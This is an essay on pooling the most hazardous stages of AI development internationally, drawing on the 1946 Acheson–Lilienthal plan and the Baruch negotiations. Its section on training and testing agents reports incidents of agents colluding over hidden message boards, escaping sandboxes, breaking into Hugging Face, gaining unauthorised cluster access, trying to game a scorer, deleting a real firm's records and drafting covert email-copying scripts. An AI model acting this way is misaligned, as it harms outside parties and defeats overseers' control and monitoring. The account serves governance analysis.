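# Joint international operation of the most hazardous stages of AI development

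## What pooling the hazardous stages of AI development would mean

Joint international operation of AI development is a proposal for several states to own and run the most dangerous parts of building advanced AI through a common body, and to give up doing that work separately. The idea comes from atomic energy. In 1946, a committee working for the US State Department proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, because its members doubted that inspectors could police nationally run programs. Writers on AI governance revived the idea in the 2020s, usually as one option among several.

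Under pooling, states would together carry out the most hazardous steps in building AI. The main alternative is inspection, in which states keep their own programmes and let outsiders check that those programmes stay within agreed limits. Both respond to competition among the handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, that build the most capable AI systems. A developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that does not. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists the resulting temptation to cut corners, along with free-riding and cheating, among the incentives that any international regime must deal with.

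A stage of AI development is hazardous if that step alone can cause or enable a catastrophe. States can pool a hazardous stage only if it happens in a few places that they can find and guard, and some stages meet this condition much better than others.

### Chips and frontier training

Building an advanced AI system takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Although the chips are harmless in themselves, a developer whom nobody is watching could acquire enough of them to carry out every later stage in secret.

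Chip supply is also the most concentrated of the stages. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Governments already make use of this concentration. By 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had export controls that prevented the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making machines to China (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 2023).

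Compute has other properties that make it suitable for control. Large clusters of chips are bulky and use a lot of power, so outsiders can find them. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which is impossible with an algorithm that is already public. Control becomes harder once chips have left the factory. The Scientific Advisory Board warns of smuggling, and of developers who rent data-centre capacity in another country to escape controls in their own.

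The chips' most demanding use is the frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at least as capable as any yet built. During the run, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the model predicts its training data well. The model does not yet act on anything outside the computation. The danger comes from the finished model, whose abilities nobody has measured and which others may want to steal. Nobody can simply read those abilities off the weights, and the Board considers present techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for verifying its abilities to another party.

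Frontier training runs are easy to confine, at least for now, because they are so large. According to the Board, the compute they use has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, a sixteenfold increase every two years. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the performance of a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. A shared facility could therefore stay at the frontier only by continuing to expand, and it would have little control over abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. If those older abilities are already dangerous, confining frontier runs would do little more than delay the danger.

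### Training and testing agents

After the first long run, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes as using feedback to improve how models behave. Much of this training involves agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools, for example by running code or searching the web. An agent in training works on real computers, inside a closed-off environment called a sandbox, before it has finished the training that should make it reliable. Tests for dangerous capabilities carry a similar risk, because testers give the model harmful tasks without some of the public version's safeguards to find out the worst it can do.

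Both stages went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May and June in reinforcement-learning runs for research models that the company did not intend to release. Many of the agents in those runs were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed.

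From 8 July OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a system must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. Agents set up a new message board, got out onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Over the following days agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

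METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest picture of the attack's scale. It was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, though no person had directed them to. Some agents declined to take part. Many had been given impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check that the agents were trying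 to defeat.

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved, delayed frontier training runs and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered the July tests. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor that skipped such measures would have avoided both, and advocates of pooling hope to remove this competitive pressure.

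A second failure followed within weeks, on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run that should have had no access to the live internet got round a network restriction and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, citing OpenAI's own report, says the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI permanently dropped that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) rates the incident as less severe than the earlier ones, which seems right, but it is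 troubling because the agent did this even though, according to OpenAI, the feedback in that run already penalised the behaviour correctly.

The problem affected more than one company. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* lists four incidents that Anthropic, a rival US developer, disclosed between July and September, all from tests in which someone had mistakenly connected models to the internet. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a further case from some weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

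The incidents were not catastrophic. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. They matter to the argument because a model that the public could not use did damage outside the company developing it. Rules that apply at release come too late to prevent that. In September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister announced a declaration that calls for international standards, mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on marketing systems that fail. Such a ban would not have applied to the July model, which did its damage during a test and which OpenAI never planned to release.

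It is less clear that the incidents support joint operation over inspection. A laboratory run jointly by ten governments would train with much the same methods, and its agents might escape as OpenAI's did. Pooling would reduce the number of places where this could happen and change who found out about it. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI by invitation, for six days in all. OpenAI set the period they could examine, excluded the earlier training incidents and its own response from the scope, and could redact any non-public information. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI was forthcoming, but also that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced judgement calls in the drafting.

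Companies have been slow to volunteer such information. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier episode in which its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites the security firm Manifold, which examined 59 publicly reported incidents and found a median delay of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure. (Manifold sells AI security, and its count excludes incidents that never became public.) Inspectors with treaty rights would be in a stronger position than METR, but they would still depend on the developer's records. Staff of a joint laboratory would keep the records themselves, though even that guarantees little, since people inside OpenAI had seen the first signs about seven weeks before the company understood what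 was happening.

Both stages need the model's weights and a large bank of computers, so they can be confined to the site of the training run. That site then needs to be isolated from outside networks, because an agent being tested on a connected machine could reach any other connected machine.

### AI research, stored weights and public use

Developers also use their own models to work on the code and experiments that produce the next model. A failure at this stage need not involve an escape, because the model has legitimate access to the developer's machines. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which a model working inside the company had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour but missed some. In one missed case, the model connected to other running machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged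 all the missed cases to be low-severity.

The more serious hazard is that AI systems could make AI research much faster. This would shorten the breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability, and leave everyone else less time to notice and respond. States could confine the computers that run this research, since useful experiments take many chips. The results would be harder to confine, because a better training method may fit into a few pages of text and lets whoever has it do the same work with fewer chips.

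Once a model exists, someone has to store its weights, which are a computer file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, without repeating a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Stealing enriched uranium, by contrast, means carrying away physical material, which leaves less in the store. Running a stolen model takes chips, but far fewer than training it.

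A single guarded building could hold the weights of a jointly owned model, but one leak would permanently end the owners' exclusive control. OpenAI could quarantine its July model because it held the copies itself. A joint body would have to secure its copies with staff from several countries, whose governments would each gain from a private copy, and on the territory of a host state that could seize the site. If a member left the arrangement with the weights, the others would keep their copy but lose exclusive control.

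Training a model requires scarce hardware from a short supply chain, but the product is a file. Controls therefore work best early, and an agreement that waits until a dangerous model exists has given up its strongest source of leverage.

Deployment, the release of a system to users, is the stage that states are least able to confine, because a system's value depends on its being widely available. The risk at this stage is mostly misuse. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests over the internet, which at least prevents them from taking the model. But a joint body that controlled only the most advanced development would not have covered the drug company's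 work, which a small firm did without a frontier training run.

The stages suited to pooling are those between chip supply and deployment: the frontier training run, the training and testing of agents, AI-driven research on the next model, and the custody of weights. These stages need the same chips and the same weights, so separating them would mean sending the weights between sites. States can monitor chip supply where it already is. Deployment calls for ordinary regulation of products and users, whoever built the model.

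### Inspection, denial, shared research and joint operation

The term "international cooperation on AI" covers several quite different arrangements. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens to each state's own advanced programme.

Under inspection, development continues within limits. Emery‑Xu and colleagues distinguish caps on the technology that states enforce themselves from verification by an international body. The usual model for international verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. That system applies largely to regional powers. The great powers matter most for AI, but as Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out, these states have not accepted anything similarly invasive.

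Members of a club of denial also keep their own programmes, but agree to deny the technology to everybody else, perhaps with some shared norms about its use. Emery‑Xu and colleagues call the fullest version "NPT+", after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and regard it as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies. Such a club can slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it does nothing about accidents in its members' own laboratories. The incidents of 2026 all came from companies that any such club would count as insiders.

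A shared research centre would add a new programme while existing ones continued. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ho and colleagues propose a similar "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. They see two difficulties: developers may not grant the access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies doing the dangerous work. The second is a problem only because the companies would continue that work. Such a centre could produce better safety methods for everyone, but it would not relieve the competitive pressure on the developers who have to apply them.

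Joint operation replaces national programmes, at least for the stages it covers. Shared ownership of a building is not enough. For instance, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and secure together, where they could run sensitive computations to verify claims about one another's models. Using these centres for inspection would not count as joint operation, because each state would still develop its own models elsewhere.

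An international monopoly goes further than joint operation. A group of states could merge their frontier programmes and still leave the rest of the world free to start its own. Under a monopoly, only one international body may develop the technology at its most advanced level, and the ban extends to states and companies that never joined. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring than verified limits on national programmes, but might reduce national sovereignty. Presumably, this is because inspectors of a lawful national programme have to look closely at secret work to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones, while inspectors enforcing a monopoly would only have to detect that a national programme exists.

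Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible, so they do not conclude that a monopoly is the best choice. One of their objections to verified limits also applies to joint operation. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. A state that hands its frontier programme to a common body accepts a severe restriction of that kind, though in exchange it gets a share in the technology, which a limit alone would not give it.

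The monitoring advantage is also smaller for AI than the basic argument suggests, because the chips that serve a finished model to the public can also train a new one. Unless states gave up large data centres altogether, they would still lawfully use them for deployment under a joint monopoly on frontier training, and inspectors would have to check that the centres were used for nothing else.

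## The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal plan: why its authors preferred ownership to inspection

In 1946, five consultants to the US State Department proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Most people call their paper, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official whose committee appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them.

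Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that had supplied electricity to the wartime bomb project. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three came from industry. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne headed engineering policy at General Electric.

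In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They reasoned that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep them to itself. The United Nations was about to create a commission on the subject, and the United States needed a proposal to take to it. The consultants worked on the proposal almost full time for seven weeks, visiting the bomb project's sites and questioning its scientists and engineers. They had expected only to list the alternatives, but they agreed unanimously on a single plan, which they offered as "a place to begin".

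The consultants judged a plan largely by the warning it would give, because they believed atomic war would favour whoever struck first. A plan had to expose a state preparing to make bombs early enough for others to act, and its collapse should not leave a country such as the United States at a disadvantage. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, attributes the same belief to the wartime scientists, some of whom compared the situation to two men with machine guns in one room. The notes call the threat exaggerated, because a state that can protect its own bombs can strike back, and so may deter an attack. If that is right, a late warning would be less disastrous than the consultants supposed, and the case for very strict controls is weaker.

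The plan depends on a few facts about uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that splits easily and releases energy. An enrichment plant raises that share, slightly for most reactor fuel and much further for a bomb. A reactor also turns some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract for new fuel or bombs.

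### Why inspection alone would not give security

The consultants first tried to make the obvious plan of 1945 work, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check that states obeyed. Their main difficulty was that the same plant can make both fuel and bomb material. If states could lawfully run such plants, inspectors would have to establish what each government did with the product and what it intended to do.

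Inspection would take a great many inspectors with very broad powers. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, the type of enrichment plant then in use. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would be foreigners with special privileges asking about industrial secrets, and the consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. Some officials would obstruct, threaten or bribe them, or be accused of doing so. Each such incident would amount to one country publicly questioning another's honesty.

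The consultants considered rivalry between states a more serious problem than any of these. A government that suspects its neighbour of secret work has a reason to start its own, even if the suspicion is wrong. A ban does not remove that suspicion, and it may make cheating more attractive, because a state that cheats while the others comply gains the largest lead. The consultants believed that as long as states owned plants they could turn to making bombs, this pressure would overwhelm any inspection system.

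The consultants do not explain where the figure of 300 came from, and it does not seem prohibitive for a huge plant on which a country's survival might depend. Later experience also suggests that they were too pessimistic about inspecting plants that a state admits to having. In the foreword to Jones's *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), judges that the agency can give reasonable assurance about a declared plutonium programme. He also thinks it would probably detect the sudden removal of a significant amount of used fuel from stocks under its supervision. This only partly answers the consultants, who were worried about rivalry among the strongest states, where the IAEA does least.

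### Why a monopoly would make violations obvious

The consultants proposed forbidding the hazardous activities themselves to everyone except an international body. Their simplest example is uranium mining. If any state may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still follow the ore through refining and enrichment to learn whether all of it went into fuel. But if only the international body may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light", to which other states could respond without waiting for proof that anyone had misused the product.

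The Acheson–Lilienthal report applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. Under inspection, a state could build a reactor openly, run it lawfully for years and break the agreement only when it diverted some plutonium. If only the international body were allowed to build such reactors, a state would break the agreement as soon as it started building one, and other states would have the whole construction period to react. Interference with one of the body's own reactors would be an equally clear signal.

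The Acheson-Lilienthal report is the origin of the claim that a monopoly needs less invasive monitoring. Suppose a country has fifty lawful mines and secretly diverts ore from one. Inspectors would need accurate accounts from all fifty to detect the diversion. If the international body owned the fifty mines, its own staff would keep those accounts, and it would only need to look for mines it did not own.

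The argument requires something that every bomb programme needs and few people have an innocent reason to possess. Uranium met both conditions in 1946. Barnard and colleagues explain that it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Uranium then had few commercial uses. It also seemed to occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, which limited the area surveyors would have to cover.

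According to Nuclear Policy 101, experts of the time wrongly thought uranium was extremely scarce. The consultants were more careful, describing it as fairly abundant overall and expecting prospectors to find many new sources. More deposits would have made the search for unauthorised mines longer and more expensive, but would not have defeated the argument, since such mines would still have been illegal. How well the argument applies to AI depends on whether AI has an equally good bottleneck.

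A clear signal also helps only if other nations act on it. The consultants wanted to give them time to respond, alone or together, but did not specify penalties. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised plan that added penalties no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

### Why the international body should do research

Inspectors must be able to recognise what they are looking for. The consultants expected atomic technology to change quickly, and thought that a body with only police duties would soon fall behind. It could not search for a factory that worked on a principle its staff had never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were hard to hide because they were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity. Barnard and colleagues thought this would probably always be true of enrichment plants, but warned that it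 was "not a law of nature". Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which made much smaller enrichment plants possible.

The consultants therefore wanted the international body to lead the field by prospecting for ore, designing reactors and studying atomic explosives. They had two reasons for including weapons research in a plan to prevent atomic war. Nobody yet knew what kinds of atomic weapon were possible, and they considered this ignorance dangerous in itself. They also wanted the international body, rather than rival states, to make those discoveries.

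The research would also help with recruitment. Looking for evidence of other people's bad faith is dreary work, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take it up or stay in it. They expected a pure inspectorate to attract the sort of man who had enforced Prohibition. The airlines, by contrast, had drawn able young people because they were a growing industry. A body that developed power reactors and produced radioactive materials for medicine could offer scientists a career. Its staff could then visit national plants as engineers giving advice, and would notice more than an inspector who had never run a plant.

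These are good reasons to give the body its own laboratories, but weaker reasons to give it a monopoly. An inspectorate could run a research centre and use it to attract scientists while national programmes continued. The consultants' best reply is that such a centre would still be at a disadvantage, because a state planning to cheat would conceal the discoveries that made cheating possible. A monopoly would leave fewer rival laboratories that could make such discoveries.

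### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants did not want the international body to own the whole industry. According to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a complete monopoly "would be hard to live under" and would cause, to a lesser degree, the same irritation and deceit they expected from inspection. They also wanted plenty of experts outside the body, partly to keep it from becoming inbred and bureaucratic.

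They therefore divided the field into dangerous and non-dangerous activities. Making a bomb requires getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of suitable quality, and making a weapon out of that. They classed an activity as dangerous if it accomplished any one of these steps, or could do so after minor changes. Mining counted as dangerous even though nobody can make a bomb from ore alone.

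| Activity | Who would carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | International body | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | International body | Can produce bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | International body | Can produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | International body | Leads directly to weapons |
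| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Nations and private organisations | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors | Nations and private organisations, under licence | Involves too little material, in an unsuitable form |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Nations and private organisations, under licence and supervision | A state would need two or three years to turn the fuel into a few weapons |

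Power reactors were hard to classify as safe or dangerous. The consultants classed some as safe because they wanted national and private companies to have a share in atomic power, and because diverting the fuel to weapons would take several conspicuous steps. The operator would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, purify it in a major industrial plant and build a weapons factory. But the fuel for safe reactors could come only from the dangerous plants. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous ones, so the international body would produce roughly half of the world's atomic power.

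The Acheson–Lilienthal report treats the division between safe and dangerous activities as subject to change. New discoveries could make a safe activity dangerous, so the international body would have to keep reviewing the boundary, which was another reason for it to do research. The report leaves open how the body would take back an activity once national companies had invested in it.

### The problem with denatured material

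Denaturing means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element, so that it becomes unsuitable for weapons but still works as fuel. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes because they behave alike. To undo the mixing, a state would need a smaller plant of the same general kind as those at Oak Ridge. If denaturing worked, the international body could lease fuel to a country without giving it the means to make a bomb. Time magazine called the claim that denaturing would work the "heart & soul" of the report.

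The government qualified the claim within a fortnight. On 9 April, the State Department (1946) published a statement by twelve experts from the bomb project, two of whom, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had helped to write the report. They said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself, and that the report had never said it could. A state would probably need one to three years to build the necessary plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. In certain cases denaturing would not prevent a bomb, but would make it much less effective. The experts still thought that denaturing would help the plan.

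The claim about denatured uranium has proved fairly accurate, since the material still needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb. The claim about plutonium was much less accurate. Power reactors normally produce plutonium with a high proportion of the isotopes that were supposed to spoil it for weapons. In 1976 the US government publicly acknowledged that bomb-makers could use this plutonium, and in 1977 it disclosed that it had successfully tested such a weapon in 1962. Jones, who belonged to the research team that pressed for the 1976 admission, adds that Sweden and Pakistan both once based their weapons plans on such plutonium.

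The physicist Alexander DeVolpi disagrees, arguing that plutonium from fuel that has spent long enough in a reactor is "effectively demilitarized". But his claim is about military-quality weapons, and a system of control must also prevent cruder ones. Heinonen notes that the IAEA applies the same safeguards to plutonium whatever its mixture of isotopes.

Without denatured plutonium, licensed power reactors could not safely burn plutonium fuel. Switching them to denatured uranium would not solve the problem, because some of the added uranium-238 turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. The international body would then have had to choose between supervising national power reactors closely, which the consultants thought would fail, and owning them all, which they thought countries would find hard to tolerate. The case for owning mines and enrichment plants is unaffected, because it does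 not depend on denaturing.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed a United Nations agency with its own charter, called the Atomic Development Authority. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stocks. It would build and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries that wanted a research or power reactor would submit the design for approval and lease the fuel. Because the authority would still own the fuel, the lease would give its staff a right to visit the reactor.

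Ownership would also allow the authority to design its plants to be easy to check, whereas an inspector has to work with plants that others have designed. The authority could leave a deposit unmined if its output was hard to audit, or choose the enrichment method that was easier to control. It could also consider local politics when deciding where to build and whom to employ. This advantage avoids the difficulties of denaturing, and it applies to any technology in which a plant's layout affects how easily someone can steal from it.

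The authority's staff would come from many countries. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the authority much as committees of the US Congress oversee American agencies. The consultants left many practical questions to later negotiators, including how to compensate mine owners, which mines to run when the world did not need them all, and what to charge for electricity. They suggested that the authority hand over the electricity from its own plants at the plant gate, so each host state could decide how to distribute it.

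### Spreading the plants among countries

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. Other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposes that the authority build similar plants in other countries and distribute its stocks among them until no state had a marked advantage.

The consultants did not think that guards could stop a host state from seizing a plant on its territory, and they thought a United Nations force could be little more than a token. They relied on the other powers having plants too, so that a seizure would not leave those powers behind. The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it economically could. On these assumptions, a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war, and everyone would know about the seizure from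 the start.

Spreading the plants among countries protects the other states from falling behind if one state seizes the plants on its territory, but it does not keep the peace. The other states would naturally respond by seizing the plants on their own territory. The consultants expected this, and wrote that the United States would have time to prepare for atomic war if it took over the facilities available to it. One defection could therefore start an arms race in which the major powers began roughly level. Countries without a plant would not be protected from falling behind. Spreading the plants would also shorten some countries' breakout time by giving them equipment and experienced workers that they would otherwise have lacked for years.

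### Handing over American plants and knowledge

The United States would give up its lead in stages. The authority would take control of raw materials first, production plants later and work on explosives last. Information would follow a similar order. In their letter accompanying the report, Acheson's committee distinguished four points of disclosure:

1. During the negotiations, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work.
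2. Once the authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When it was ready to run production plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
4. When it was ready to take over research on explosives, it would learn how to build the bomb.

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save up to a year for an industrial country that could otherwise make atomic weapons within five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could work that fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years later. The consultants argued more soundly that the American monopoly was temporary, and that the United States would therefore be trading away something it was going to lose anyway.

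The schedule favoured the United States. Other countries would have to admit the authority's geologists early, while the plan set no date by which the Americans had to stop making bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report openly says that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have the plants on its soil. The consultants treated the timing as a matter for negotiators that affected only whether countries would accept the plan, not whether it would work. But acceptance affected whether it would work, because the authority could not control uranium in countries that stayed out. A country asked to open its territory first, with no date for American disarmament, had reason to doubt that the later stages would ever come.

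### What inspection would still have to do

The plan combined ownership with inspection. Barnard and colleagues call inspection a vital component of any system of control, and say that they were looking for ways to make it simple enough to work. The authority's geologists would need a permanent right to return to any region and survey it again. If the authority suspected secret work at a site where it had no right of entry, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the authority in. The consultants hoped to avoid large-scale inspection except in the control of raw materials.

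Whether they could have done so depends on how hard it is to hide a complete bomb programme, and the report is inconsistent on this. At one point the consultants warn that a state might conceal even a vast effort. Later they say the effort from mine to bomb is so large, and has so many unusual parts, that it should be impossible to hide. The United States had itself built Oak Ridge in secret during the war.

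Secret plants have proved harder to deal with than known ones. Heinonen calls them the Achilles' heel of the present system, citing the Al Kibar reactor in Syria and the Fordow enrichment plant in Iran, where other countries had to rely heavily on intelligence from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority would have faced the same problem. Ownership mainly simplifies the supervision of known plants, a task inspectors have since learned to do reasonably well.

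International ownership would still have helped against secret plants in two ways. Any trace of enrichment outside the authority would have proved a violation, whatever its purpose. Governments would also have had no lawful mines or enrichment plants of their own from which to divert ore, equipment and staff. This second advantage was only partial, because people would still have gained relevant skills at national laboratories and licensed reactors.

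Ownership would have made more difference when a state left the agreement openly. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw and use the materials it already has to make weapons. North Korea did so, and tested a bomb three years after withdrawing. Under the 1946 plan, the plants and materials would have belonged to the authority. A government could still have seized them, but it would have had no legal claim to them, and the other members would have known at once.

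## The Baruch Plan negotiations, 1946–1949: why the plan was not adopted

The United Nations created its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, two months before the consultants finished their report. The Commission had twelve members and reported to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a decision. The Commission had to propose ways of sharing basic science, controlling atomic energy, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting states that complied from violations by others. The founding resolution called for work in separate stages, each creating the confidence needed for the next, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on what the first stage should be.

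President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress and conservative opinion, and add that Truman soon regretted it. Their study, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Centre for the Governance of AI), draws on the episode for lessons about later technologies. Baruch had the power to make policy as well as present it, and refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants' plan. He presented his own version to the Commission on 14 June 1946.

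### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the core of the consultants' plan, an international authority that would run the dangerous plants and have the sole right to study atomic explosives.

Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance: having or using a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing one of the authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so each of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted them to give up that veto for these offences. He estimated that a state seizing a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret,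 which left little time for debate.

Baruch also loosened control of raw materials. He spoke of bringing uranium under the authority's "dominion" rather than having the authority run every mine, and he left the form of control to depend on local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as leaving mining and refining to private industry. If they are right, the change damaged the plan's best argument, because an illegal mine would no longer have stood out.

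Several Americans thought the fight over the veto was a mistake. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Dean Acheson in June that raising enforcement was unwise while the Commission was still exploring what an authority should do. Acheson himself, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto made no practical difference. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and a Security Council vote would neither stop them nor make the war less dangerous. By then Baruch had publicly called the veto issue essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

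The veto mattered more to the Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international control body would probably be American in practice. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to want a veto over the body's ordinary decisions as well as over punishment, and its delegates asked for both.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

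Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. States would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, the signatories would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violators severely.

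Gromyko had a separate proposal for organising control, but it was to come later. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, records his position that states should consider measures to ensure compliance only after the convention was in force. Each government would punish offenders within its own borders, so the arrangement had no obvious way to deal with a government that was itself the offender.

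The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, attacked this weakness in July. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, another press report, describes him listing earlier bans that had failed, from poisoned wells to dum-dum bullets. Thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, yet all the major states had continued to study them. Gromyko replied, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee peace. The consultants had similar doubts about inspection, but they had concluded that states needed something stronger, while Gromyko was proposing something weaker.

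### Who would have been exposed

States cannot carry out every part of such an agreement at once. The side that acts first has to rely on the other to act later, and no court could have forced either the United States or the Soviet Union to follow through. Each government proposed an order of steps that put most of the risk of acting first on the other.

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have been exposed from the first survey of its uranium until the United States gave up its last bomb, and the plan set no date for that. Baruch said that his country would stop making bombs once a control system was working and the penalties were in place. He also said that a country giving up such a weapon would need protection against germ weapons, gas and perhaps war itself, which made it hard to say how much protection would be enough.

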